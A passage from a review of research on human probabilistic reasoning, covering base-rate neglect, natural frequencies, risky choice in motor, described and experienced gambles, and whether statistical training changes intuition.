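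These figures show that the methods and the verdict changed together, but not that one caused the other. There were 604 experiments but only one change of verdict, and feedback, practice, physical objects and subject matter all changed at about the same time. The researchers also had different aims: Edwards compared each person's estimates with the correct ones over a long series, while Kahneman and Tversky compared groups to find out which features of a problem affected the answers. Lejarraga and Hertwig accept that this makes it impossible to compare accuracy across the original studies. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers have to give people the same problem with and without it.

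Practice and feedback also did not fully correct people's errors, since Edwards's participants were too cautious even though they gave many estimates and learned the answer after each series. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* applies a model of base-rate neglect to a task in which people see beads one at a time, so the bias does not seem to be limited to written problems.

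Random error could explain part of the conflict, a possibility that Lejarraga and Hertwig take from work by Erev and colleagues. If the right answer is 97%, errors have far more room to go down than up, so the average answer will look conservative. If the right answer is 8%, errors will mostly push answers up, as if people had neglected a low base rate. The same careless but otherwise sound reasoner could seem to give a base rate too much weight in one experiment and too little in another.

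### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

A reader can get rid of most of the arithmetic in the disease problem without any training if the researcher rewrites it. With percentages, she reads that 15% of people are ill, that 80% of ill people test positive and that 20% of well people do. She then has to:

1. subtract 15% from 100% to find that 85% are well;
2. multiply 0.15 by 0.80 to get 0.12;
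3. multiply 0.85 by 0.20 to get 0.17;
4. add 0.12 and 0.17 to get 0.29;
5. divide 0.12 by 0.29 to get 41%.

With natural frequencies, she reads that 15 of 100 people are ill and 12 of those 15 test positive, while 17 of the 85 well people test positive. She can skip the first three steps. She adds 12 and 17, and if the question asks for an answer in the form "__ out of __", she can write "12 out of 29" without dividing. She can also ignore the base rate, because the 12 already reflects how uncommon the illness is.

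Not every count has this effect. "80 out of every 100 ill people" and "20 out of every 100 well people" also use whole numbers, but they leave out how many people are ill, so all five steps remain. Both sides in the dispute over natural frequencies agree that such counts help little.

Cosmides and Tooby gave participants a frequency version of the doctors' problem, and 72% solved it. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* compares this with the doctors' 18%, but the comparison overstates the benefit of the format. Cosmides and Tooby also tested different people, explained false positives more fully, and stated that the test detects every case, which the original had left out. Fenwick and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found lower success rates, about 4% with probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies.

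A sixfold improvement from a change of wording is good evidence that the form of the information explains part of the difficulty. But about three-quarters of people still fail when they only have to pick out two numbers, add them and compare one of them with the sum.

### Evolved frequencies or nested sets

Cosmides and Tooby argued that people have evolved a special mechanism for reasoning about frequencies, which takes counts as input and does not work on the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the milder claim that people have procedures suited to information encountered case by case, and that percentages are the wrong input for those procedures, much as Roman numerals would be for a pocket calculator.

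Supporters of the nested-sets explanation think counts help because they make it obvious how the groups fit inside one another. The 12 people belong both to the 15 who are ill and to the 29 who test positive. If this is right, anything else that makes the groups clear should help too, and there is a good deal of evidence that it does. According to the same meta-analysis, adding a diagram to a problem with percentages raises the success rate from 4% to 26%, about the same rate as natural frequencies achieve alone. Diagrams also raise success with natural frequencies, from 24% to 47%.

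Fenwick and colleagues describe several narrower tests. Girotto and Gonzalez improved answers to problems without frequencies by asking separately for the two numbers that make up the final ratio. Sirota and colleagues found that more realistic icons in a diagram made no difference, although one might expect a mechanism for counting real things to respond to them. Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students tree diagrams with all the necessary figures filled in, and the students solved 73% of the problems when the figures were percentages and 80% when they were counts.

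Percentages can even work better than counts. Suppose the disease problem asks how likely a person is to be ill and also test positive. A diagram with probabilities can show the answer, 12%, while with a diagram of counts the reader must find the 12 and the 100 and combine them. On questions of this type, Stegmüller and colleagues found more correct answers with probabilities than with frequencies in three of the five formats they tested. This would be expected if people do better when fewer steps remain, but it is hard to explain if the mind prefers frequencies.

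Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their critics confuse natural frequencies with frequencies in general, and that clear groups and easier arithmetic were part of their account from the start. This reply is fair and leaves evolution as the main disagreement. Comparing formats on paper is a poor way to settle it because, as Mandel notes, a written problem with natural frequencies is still a summary, while people in the Paleolithic would have met the cases one at a time. The evidence fits the nested-sets account better than a mechanism that works only on counts.

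Much of the difficulty is in understanding the text. Ottley and colleagues raised the success rate from about 5% to over 40% by rewording a problem, without adding a diagram. Krynski and Tenenbaum raised it from 16% to 42% by giving a cause for false positives, such as benign cysts, though in later experiments causal explanations often reduced the size of errors without producing correct answers. Most of the fourth-graders whom Gigerenzer and colleagues tested could find the exact Bayesian answer from natural frequencies shown as rows of icons. Children therefore seem able to reason about groups when they can see them.

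### Who gets the answer right

Average scores hide large differences between people. Most studies have used very low base rates and very accurate tests, so Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, used a much wider range of both and analysed each participant separately. One group ignored the base rate almost entirely, and another took almost full account of it. Averaging the two groups would suggest moderate neglect, which most of these participants did not show.

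A Bayesian model best described the people who used the base rate, while a weighted sum of the figures in the problem best described those who ignored it. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, and no sum with fixed weights will reproduce its results across many problems. People in this study who read the same words therefore differed in what they computed, so processes can differ even when everyone is answering formal problems.

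Woike and colleagues sorted more than 10,000 answers differently, by checking whether each matched the result of a simple rule to within 0.1%. Fenwick and colleagues list the six rules that they identified. The table applies these rules to the disease and breast-screening problems.

| Rule | Disease problem | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive test if ill | 80% | 80% |
| 100% minus the false positive rate | 80% | 90.4% |
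| Probability of a positive test if ill, minus the false positive rate | 60% | 70.4% |
| Base rate × probability of a positive test if ill | 12% | 0.8% |
| Base rate alone | 15% | 1% |
| Bayes' theorem | 41% | 7.8% |

These rules accounted for about 64% of answers to problems with probabilities. People whose answers matched Bayes' theorem also took longer and mostly reported using all three figures. Stengard and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence for simple rules of this kind. Both studies found that people differ in method as well as in accuracy. Neither study can show whether those who reached the Bayesian answer multiplied probabilities or, for example, imagined 100 people and counted.

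People who are good with numbers do better on problems given in either percentages or natural frequencies. Supporters of the nested-sets explanation take this as a sign that people have to work out the groups deliberately, while Gary Brase, who favours the frequency explanation, thinks that numerate people are better at turning the problem into frequencies. Johnson and Tubau found that less numerate people succeeded only when both the wording and the numbers were as clear as possible, whereas more numerate people coped with harder versions. However, numeracy predicts little about performance on the hardest problems, because almost everyone fails them.

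Fenwick and colleagues propose treating the success of the few people who solve these problems as expertise, like that of a chess master. They suggest that people acquire tools that could include Bayes' theorem, diagrams on paper or in the mind, causal models, and methods for working out which groups a text refers to. An expert has more of these tools and chooses among them more reliably. On this view, natural frequencies would make one tool easier for beginners to use, and people could do without natural frequencies once they had other tools.

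This account explains why some people solve problems stated in percentages without help, which the other two accounts mostly don't address. So far it is more a research plan than a tested theory. Fenwick and colleagues' evidence that mathematically trained people do well across difficult formats comes from their own unpublished study, and they say that nobody has yet specified or tested how people choose a tool. They propose to compare experts with novices, recording participants' eye movements and having them think aloud.

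The account can explain the doctors' answers, since experience with patients need not teach anyone to combine a base rate with a test result. The 1971 psychologists' answers are harder for it to explain. Many of them presumably knew how to calculate the chance that a study will succeed but seem not to have used that knowledge, and the mathematical psychologists gave much the same answers as the others. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to do this calculation before every study, because they doubted that experience would correct the intuition.

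## The same gamble met as a movement, as experience and as numbers

The psychologist Andreas Jarvstad says in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Know When to Move On* that there are "two almost parallel stories" about human decisions. The story that people decide badly comes mainly from studies of gambles they read about, while the story that they decide well comes mainly from studies of pointing and perception.

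But the experiments also differ in practice, feedback and scoring. A person who does better at pointing might be reasoning differently there, or reasoning the same way under easier conditions. To tell which, researchers have to give her the same chances of the same prizes in both forms.

Jarvstad (2012) points out in *The optimality of perception and cognition* that comparing a participant with an ideal agent in each task is not enough, because the verdict depends partly on how much the agent's earnings vary by luck. She counts as suboptimal only if she earns less than the agent does in at least 97.5% of its runs. Suppose she earns 95% of the agent's average. She fails if the agent's earnings have a standard deviation of 2%, which puts the cut-off at about 96%, but passes if the standard deviation is 4%, which puts it at about 92%.

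### A lottery made of pointing

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, turned written lotteries into movements. They trained people to point quickly and measured each person's precision, so that they could give each person a bar that she would hit with a known probability. Someone with a steadier hand got a narrower bar for the same probability. Suppose a person's touches scatter sideways around the middle of a tall bar with a standard deviation of 4 mm. She will hit a bar 10.3 mm wide 80% of the time and a bar 2 mm wide 20% of the time. If hitting the wider bar earns $36, choosing it is the same as choosing an 80% chance of $36.

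Each person chose between pairs of bars and also between the same lotteries written as numbers. In the first experiment, people took more risks with the bars. This might be because they valued the money differently or because they weighed the chances differently, so Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate both for each person. It used 120 pairs of lotteries, with chances from 20% to 96% and prizes from $30 to $150.

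Their analysis used cumulative prospect theory, in which a person multiplies the subjective value of a prize by a weight that depends on its probability. Researchers infer the weight from her choices and do not ask her for it. For a probability p, Wu and colleagues used this formula for the weight:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, and if γ is above 1, the reverse is true. For any γ, the weight is correct at a probability of about 37%.

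With numbers, people typically overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones, as in earlier research, but the same people did the opposite with the bars. Wu and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two tasks in how people valued the money.

The 80% chance of $36 pays $28.80 on average. Suppose a person values money in proportion to its amount and has illustrative γ values of 0.7 for numbers and 1.3 for bars. When the gamble is shown as numbers, she gives the 80% a weight of 0.70, so the gamble is worth $25.37 to her. When it is shown as a bar, she gives the 80% a weight of 0.87, so the gamble is worth $31.23. The table adds three more gambles from the experiment.

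| Gamble | Average payoff | Worth to her in numbers | Worth to her as a bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% chance of $30 | $28.80 | $26.97 | $29.53 |
| 80% chance of $36 | $28.80 | $25.37 | $31.23 |
| 24% chance of $30 | $7.20 | $8.32 | $6.13 |
| 20% chance of $36 | $7.20 | $8.92 | $5.62 |

When the gambles are given in numbers, she prefers the 96% chance of $30 to the 80% chance of $36, but with the bars she prefers the chance of the bigger prize. When all the chances are a quarter as large, both preferences reverse.

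This also violates the independence axiom, a standard principle of rational choice, which implies that cutting both chances by the same factor should not change which gamble she prefers. She violates it with both numbers and bars, but in opposite directions. *The attraction effect in motor planning decisions* reports that Wu and colleagues found violations in both forms. Jarvstad adds that their first experiment gave no evidence that the violations were worse in either form. So people chose differently when the gambles were movements, but not more rationally.

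Wu and colleagues' result also doesn't establish that people weighted the chances differently, because they may have misjudged them. Someone who reads that her chance is 80% knows what it is, but someone looking at a bar has to estimate how often she will hit it. If she mistakes an 80% chance of hitting it for an 87% chance, she will choose exactly like someone who knows the chance is 80% and gives it a weight of 0.87.

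People do misjudge such chances. Zhang and colleagues had people choose between rectangles and circles that all paid the same. As long as a higher chance still got a higher weight, distorted weights could not have changed anyone's choice, so the mistakes must have come from wrong estimates. It is less clear whether wrong estimates could produce all of Wu and colleagues' pattern. A person who imagined her touches as evenly spread, when they cluster in the middle, would judge a 20% chance of hitting a bar to be 15% and a 96% chance to be a certainty. Those errors fit the pattern, but she would also judge an 80% chance to be 74%, which does not fit.

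The reversal may not apply to movement in general either. *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* describes choices about arm movements and about leaning with the whole body. In both tasks, the typical participant overweighted small probabilities, as people usually do when probabilities are stated as numbers. The overweighting increased when participants leaned at a height, where a mistake felt more dangerous. The reversal that Wu and colleagues found may therefore be specific to pointing at bars, or to how they trained people to do it.

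### Earning about the same

Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Perceptuo-motor, cognitive, and description-based decision-making seem equally good*, compared choices that depended on movement, on mental arithmetic and on descriptions of gambles. Once they had removed other differences between the experiments, people did about equally well in all three. Knowing who was choosing helped more in predicting a choice than knowing which task it was. They concluded that choices that depended on movement had seemed better only because researchers had judged them by a different standard.

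An example in Jarvstad's thesis shows how much the standard matters. Kahneman and Tversky offered people either $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most took the certain $2,400, although the gamble pays $2,409 on average. Their choice counts as a failure to maximise average winnings, but it fell only 0.4% short of the maximum.

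An earlier study by the same group, which Jarvstad also describes, compared perception with arithmetic in decisions about when to move on to the next problem. Participants had two minutes to answer as many problems as they liked, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each mistake. Their rate of earning was:

points per second = (share correct − share wrong) / (time per answer + pause before the next problem)

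Suppose the pause is half a second, and a person is right 70% of the time if she spends half a second on a problem, 90% if she spends one second and 98% if she spends two. Over two minutes she would earn 48, 64 or 46 points, so one second is the best of the three. To calculate each participant's best time, the researchers had first measured her accuracy under six deadlines. Participants heard whether they were right while they learned the task, but not while they were earning points, so they had to rely on their sense of how accuracy improved with time.

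In one experiment, five people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, whether two numbers added up to more than 100, and whether two figures would match if rotated. They were about equally good at choosing how long to take in all three tasks. Across the tasks, one person was consistently too hasty and two were consistently slightly too cautious. In another experiment, six people were given easy and hard problems in an unpredictable order, and most adjusted their times appropriately for both dots and sums.

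People did less well when a mistake lost them more points than a correct answer earned. With penalties of up to 24 points, ten people judging dots slowed down more than they should have. They still earned, on average, about 97% of the points that the best timing would have earned, because timing close to the best earns almost as many.

Groups of five and six people are too small to rule out a modest difference between tasks. Jarvstad also accepts that decisions about time could rely on a specialised system, in which case they would reveal little about other choices. Participants learned how accurate they were at sums by doing them, much as they learned about their eyesight by looking, so the study compares two sources of experience and leaves out stated probabilities, which the 2013 study included.

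Wu's and Jarvstad's teams can both be right about their own data, because Wu's team measured the pattern of people's choices and Jarvstad's mainly measured how good the choices were. In 64 of Wu and colleagues' 120 pairs, both lotteries had the same average payoff, as in the table, so a participant could have reversed every one of those choices without changing their average winnings. Such pairs can reveal distorted weights, but they can't show whether the distortion reduces people's winnings.

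A consistent shift between tasks can also be small compared with the differences between people. If everyone's γ rose by 0.2 from numbers to bars, but people ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 on each task, knowing the person would still predict choices better than knowing the task. The pattern of choices is more useful than earnings for judging whether the two abilities differ in kind, because people can earn the same amount by different processes.

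*Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* points out that even the bar and written versions of Wu and colleagues' matched lotteries differed in two ways at once. The uncertainty with a bar comes from the person's own hand and she sees it as a width, while the uncertainty in a written lottery comes from outside her and she reads it as a number. Researchers could separate the two differences by telling people their hit rate for each bar as a percentage, or by showing an outside chance as a width, such as a slice of a spinning wheel.

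### Learning the odds by drawing

A person can also learn the odds of a gamble by watching how it turns out. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half of them read a description of each option. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see an outcome, then chose one to play for real money. For each pair of options, 25 students read the descriptions and 25 learned by pressing the buttons.

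| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the higher average from description | Chose the higher average from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
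| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and the difference was statistically reliable for every problem except the one in the second row. People who read the descriptions chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. People who drew outcomes chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, so they tended to avoid the small chance of winning 32 points and to accept the small risk of losing 32.

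Experience did not make people better at choosing. On average across the six problems, 51% of those who read descriptions picked the option with the higher average payoff, compared with 41% of those who drew samples. Experience helped when people would otherwise have worried or hoped too much about the rare event, and hurt when they needed to take it seriously.

Hertwig and colleagues called for separate theories of risky choice from description and from experience. They note that bumblebees also seem to underrate rare events when they look for food. Bees can learn only from the flowers they visit, so people may resemble them when they too have to learn from experience.

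### What small samples explain

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that 18 of the 25 people never saw the 32 points, which one button paid with a 10% chance. Participants drew a median of only 15 times per problem, and about 7 times from that button. Someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance of seeing only zeros, and it is then sensible to take the certain 3 points. Some of the 18 missed the 32 because they drew even less.

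Small samples show a rare event at the right rate on average, but more people see it too rarely than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option where an event has a 10% chance of occurring. The expected count is two, yet about 392 people will see the event once or never, and about 323 will see it three times or more. The few who see it very often bring the average up to two, but each person makes a single choice based on their own draws.

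In the experiment, 78% of people saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability, and this affected their choices. When the rare event was good, 58% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 23% of those who had seen it less often.

People may also have given more weight to what they saw last. They chose the option with the better average in the second half of their draws 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this habit would make people neglect it even after many draws.

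Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, tested these explanations on more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. In all the experiments on choice from experience, people drew freely before making one choice that counted. They confirmed the gap and found that its size depended on the structure of the problem and that small samples were its largest cause.

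The influence of recent draws appeared only when people could decide when to stop, which suggests that it may come from stopping rather than from memory. A person who draws until one option looks clearly better will stop just after a draw that favours it, so her last draws will tend to agree with her choice even if she weights every draw equally.

Small samples do not explain the whole gap, because some of it remained when Wulff and colleagues looked at cases with practically no sampling error. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) describes three ways to isolate what is left. Researchers can keep only the choices for which the draws happened to match the stated probabilities, or they can pay people to draw many times. They can also calculate each person's weights from the frequencies that person saw, so that nobody counts as underweighting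 an event they never knew about.

According to Tiede and colleagues, two analyses using the last method, by Kellen and others and by Glöckner and others, found that people overweight rare events in both forms, and more so in experience. Someone who sees a prize once in 20 draws acts as if it were more likely than 5%, and exaggerates its likelihood more than someone who reads "5%". But someone who never sees the prize ignores it. Sampling and weighting therefore have opposite effects, and in the original experiment the effect of sampling was stronger.

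This weakens the case for two theories of choice. Most of the original gap arises because the two groups had different information, and the remaining difference is not the one Hertwig and colleagues set out to explain. Jarvstad and colleagues go further and attribute the gap to the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Using the frequencies people saw instead of the true probabilities only partly avoids this assumption, because a person who saw one win in 20 draws may remember two.

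### Attention, memory and mixed choices

Tiede and colleagues list several possible reasons why people would exaggerate rare events more after drawing. A person who has seen only a few outcomes is unsure of the probability, and may move her estimate towards the middle to be safe, so that 5% becomes 10%. She may also pay more attention to how large outcomes are than to how often they occur, and so treat a 5% chance and a 50% chance too much alike. Other studies they cite attribute distorted weights to memory, to paying more attention to one option than the other, or to learning more from some outcomes than from others.

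If these explanations are right, a weighting curve summarizes someone's choices, and several processes could produce the same curve. This applies to Wu and colleagues' curves too. A person might weight a bar and a percentage differently because she looks at them differently, even if she combines chances and prizes the same way in both tasks.

In most of these experiments, people either read descriptions of both options or drew samples from both. Outside the laboratory, people often have to compare an option they have read about with one they have experienced. Tiede and colleagues mention a patient who knows her usual medicine from experience and reads about a new one in a leaflet. They ran two experiments in which people read about one option and drew from the other, and compared these mixed choices with choices between two described or two sampled options.

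People valued money and weighted probabilities differently when both options were described than when both were sampled. When one option was described and the other sampled, these differences disappeared, and people did not systematically favour either option. They also tended to draw more from the sampled option than people did when they had to explore two, perhaps because a precise description made them want equally good information about the alternative.

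Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put both options into a common form to compare them. A patient might turn her experience into a rough percentage, or imagine the leaflet's percentage as a number of patients. If description and experience each had a fixed way of distorting probabilities, the described option should have kept its usual weights whatever the person was comparing it with. The experiments didn't find this, although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than detecting one. People could also store the two kinds of information separately and convert one only when they have to choose.

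## Whether formal training changes intuition

Someone who has studied statistics may see everyday events differently, even when nobody asks her to calculate anything. If her second meal at a restaurant is worse than a superb first one, she might suspect that she was lucky the first time, while her friend blames the chef. Psychologists have tested whether teaching can transfer formal reasoning to intuition in this way.

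In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues argued that people already have rough intuitive versions of statistical principles, and use them more when the role of chance is clear. If these versions are abstract, a lesson about drawing balls from an urn should change how people think about restaurants, but it should not if people only have separate rules for gambling, sport and so on.

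### A 25-minute lesson

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples tend to be closer to the population they come from. They divided 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey into five groups. The first group read four pages about the law and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn in which 70% were blue. In samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs, the share of blue ones typically differs from 70% by about 46, 23 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

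Another group read three everyday problems, each with an answer that applied the law, and a third group got both kinds of training. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, to check whether a hint about what the researchers wanted was enough. The last group got no training.

Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems. The table below covers only the 15 to which the law applied. In one of these, a traveller called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. An answer counted as statistical if it mentioned something like chance or sample size, and as good if it also applied the idea correctly, for example by pointing out that Keith had only a handful of plays to go on. The last column is the product of the other two.

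| Training | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| Definition only | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The definition alone, which amounted to a hint, had no detectable effect. The lesson also improved the quality of the statistical answers, which would be unexpected if it had only reminded people to mention chance.

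Some of the problems involved obvious chance, like Keith's. Others concerned measurable things, such as car repairs, or personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. Across all the groups, people gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems about chance, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about impressions. Training raised all three figures by about the same amount, although every worked example concerned something measurable.

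In a second experiment, 166 Michigan students either had no training or learned the rule with worked examples of just one type. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53% of the time, compared with 72% for those trained on examples about chance, 81% for examples about measurable things and 79% for examples about impressions. Students did no better on the type of problem their examples had covered.

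This is good evidence that people can learn a statistical rule in an abstract form. It is weaker evidence that training changes intuition, because people in the first experiment had 80 minutes for the problems, started them straight after the lesson and read in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help. Fong and colleagues also deliberately left out problems that almost nobody answers statistically without training, so brief lessons may not help with those.

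### Using the rule where it does not belong

A person who has just learned to distrust small samples might start to distrust large ones too. Fong and colleagues checked for this with problems in which the sample was large enough to trust. In one, a tax auditor examines 4,000 randomly chosen returns and finds that errors favour the taxpayer about as often as the government. Her boss insists that examining many more returns would prove her wrong. But if she found 4,000 errors, the share in the taxpayer's favour would typically be within one percentage point of the true share.

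On seven problems, people could wrongly object that a sample was too small. On three of them, about 16% of trained people did so, compared with about 10% of untrained people. On the other four, the mistake was rare or equally common with and without training. The students in the second experiment made it more often than the New Jersey participants, but this was also true of untrained students.

People who had learned only the rule were more likely to side with the auditor's boss than people who had seen worked examples, one of which involved a large sample. The rule does not specify how large a sample is large enough, so learners may need examples to judge this. In a problem about a basketball scout, people judged one conclusion based on plenty of evidence and another based on very little. None of those who wrongly rejected the well-supported conclusion for its sample size gave a good statistical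 answer about the poorly supported one. Overuse of the rule therefore seems to come mostly from people who had only half understood the lesson.

### Statistics students on the telephone

Fong and colleagues also tested students who did not know they were being tested. They telephoned 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, half in the first week of the course and half in the last, and asked them to take part in a survey of opinions on sport. None of the students voiced any suspicion.

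One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best newcomer of the season, usually does worse in his second year. A statistical answer is that a player's results vary and he won the award in an exceptionally good year. The share who gave this kind of answer rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. The others suggested causes, such as the player not trying as hard.

Another question was why the best batting average two weeks into a season is around .450, when nobody has ever finished a season with an average that high. A batter who gets a hit 30% of the time in the long run will typically be off by about .065 after 50 turns at bat, but by only about .020 after 500. With enough batters, one or two will reach .450 early by luck. The share of answers that were statistical rose from 50% to 70%, and the share of those that were good rose from 24% to 50%.

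The course made no difference on two other questions, one about whether the better of two squash players should choose a long or a short tie-breaker and one about a large study of marriage and athletic performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this. They also had no comparison group of students who took a different course, so something other than the statistics course could have contributed to the gains. Still, this experiment is their most persuasive on transfer to everyday thinking, because the students had no reason to connect the questions with their course.

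Many people do not share these gains. At the end of the course, 63% still gave no statistical reason for the rookie's decline. Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested people two weeks after a lesson on the law of large numbers. Trainees did as well as before on the subject their examples had covered. They got worse on another subject, but still did better than people with no training. Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that the improvement was statistically significant, but that most of the college students still did not apply the training to the problems.

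### Two years of graduate school

Longer training is associated with larger differences in how people reason. Fong and colleagues described a businesswoman who is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where her first meal was excellent, and asked people why. Of college students who had not studied statistics, 5% gave a statistical reason, compared with 80% of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses.

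In another version, a man who could not read Japanese chose his meals by dropping a pencil on the menu. Half the untrained students now gave a statistical answer, but only about 10% of those answers were good, compared with almost 80% of the scientists' statistical answers. So a cue can prompt people to think of chance without helping them reason well about it.

The scientists may have been better at reasoning to begin with. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) partly addressed this by testing the same graduate students at the start of their first and third years. The students were in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan. The multiple-choice test covered sample size, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and problems of method, such as whether a fall in crime is evidence that a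 police chief is competent when crime has fallen further in nearby cities.

The psychology students improved a great deal and the medical students substantially, but the law and chemistry students did not improve reliably. Verbal reasoning scores rose slightly in all four groups, so differences in the students' general development do not explain the result. Practice at the test does not explain it either, because other medical and law students who took the test twice within about six weeks did not score higher the second time.

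Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

| Students at UCLA | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology: personality, social, developmental, clinical | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| Psychology: physiological, learning, experimental | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

Only the gain in the first row is reliable. The apparent decline in the second row means little because it comes from comparing 8 students with 9. Lehman and colleagues think all psychologists learn the rules formally, but that those who study people's everyday behaviour get much more practice applying them to everyday events. If they are right, formal lessons transfer best when students also apply them to the kinds of things they will later have to judge. Medical students get such practice too, since their teachers discuss false positives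 and ask whether a particular patient's test is worth its cost.

The test did not ask anyone to calculate a probability with Bayes' theorem, so the medical students' progress does not conflict with doctors' poor answers to the disease problem. The research psychologists whom Tversky and Kahneman questioned in 1971 made errors despite their advanced training, so such training has limits even in the subjects it covers.

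### Answering before there is time to think

Lehman and colleagues told their students to take as much time as they needed, so a trained student might have had the same first impression as everyone else and then corrected it. Researchers separate a person's first impression from her second thoughts with the two-response method, in which she answers each problem twice. She has to give her first answer within a few seconds while holding a pattern in memory, which leaves her little capacity for deliberate reasoning. She then sees the problem again and can take as long as she likes.

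Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Adieu Bias* to test whether a short explanation changes the first answer or only the second. Boissin and other colleagues had already run four such studies in English, two on base rates and two on the conjunction fallacy. In a typical base-rate problem, participants are told that a study contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and that Person K, drawn at random, is brave. They then judge whether K is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman.

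The prior odds are 249 to 1 in favour of a businessman, so "fireman" is the better answer only if bravery is more than 249 times as common among firemen as among businessmen. Nobody needs to calculate this exactly. Before each problem, people memorised the positions of four crosses in a nine-square grid, and they had three seconds for their first answer.

In one of the conjunction problems, people read that Emery is 30, has studied robotics and likes artificial intelligence. They had five seconds to choose the most probable of four descriptions, including "a cashier" and "a cashier and a computer hacker".

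Between two sets of test problems, everyone worked through three practice problems without time pressure. The trained group read an explanation after each one. The explanation for the firemen problem was that some businessmen are brave too, and businessmen so outnumber firemen in the group that K is probably a businessman. The explanation for the Emery problem was that cashiers who are also hackers are a subgroup of cashiers. The training took less than five minutes. The table shows the share of correct answers to problems in which the stereotype pointed to the wrong answer.

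| Problem and answer | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, first answer | 27% | 75% | 40% | 46% |
| Base rates, considered answer | 54% | 86% | 60% | 70% |
| Conjunctions, first answer | 16% | 60% | 15% | 18% |
| Conjunctions, considered answer | 5% | 63% | 10% | 14% |

Each study had about 100 people, roughly half of them trained. The explanations also greatly improved first answers, which gained more than considered ones on base rates and somewhat less on conjunctions. Nearly all the improvement came from problems that people got right both times. If training had only taught people to correct themselves, they should have given more answers that started wrong and ended right.

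The averages don't show how much individual results differed. In the base-rate study, 58% of the trained group improved, 30% answered correctly from the start, and 12% stayed biased. On conjunction problems, 65% improved and 35% stayed biased.

In the other two studies, most of the trained people returned after two months. Their first answers on base-rate problems were 28% correct before training, 76% just after it, and 59% when they returned. On conjunction problems, the figures were 14%, 63%, and 43%. A second explanation brought accuracy back to its level just after training but no higher, and it did little for the people whom the first explanation had not helped.

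*Boosting debiasing* reports better results from more frequent practice. In that follow-up, 120 adults had two training sessions within a week, on base rates, conjunctions and a type of arithmetic puzzle, and a third two months later. Almost everyone had benefited by the end of the second session, and the effects lasted for the two months. People who stay biased after one explanation may therefore need a second one soon afterwards.

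Franiatte and colleagues gave 147 native French speakers the same three kinds of problem in French and trained 70 of them with explanations. Immediately after training, most of the trained group solved the problems, again with their first answers, so the effect probably doesn't depend on some feature of the English problems. Because 135 of the 147 had a university degree, the study doesn't show whether the result holds for people with little education.

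None of the four English studies found transfer to other kinds of problem. Training on base rates did not make people better at conjunctions, or vice versa. This effect is much narrower than the one Fong and colleagues found, though the lessons also differed. Fong's trainees learned a general principle and saw it applied in several settings, while the explanations in the English studies each dealt with one kind of problem, and the researchers had not designed them to encourage transfer.

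### What untrained people notice

A five-minute explanation probably can't create a sense of base rates from nothing. Before the practice problems, the untrained group's first answers to the base-rate problems were right 40% of the time, so some people can favour the larger group over a stereotype within three seconds without any lesson from the experimenters.

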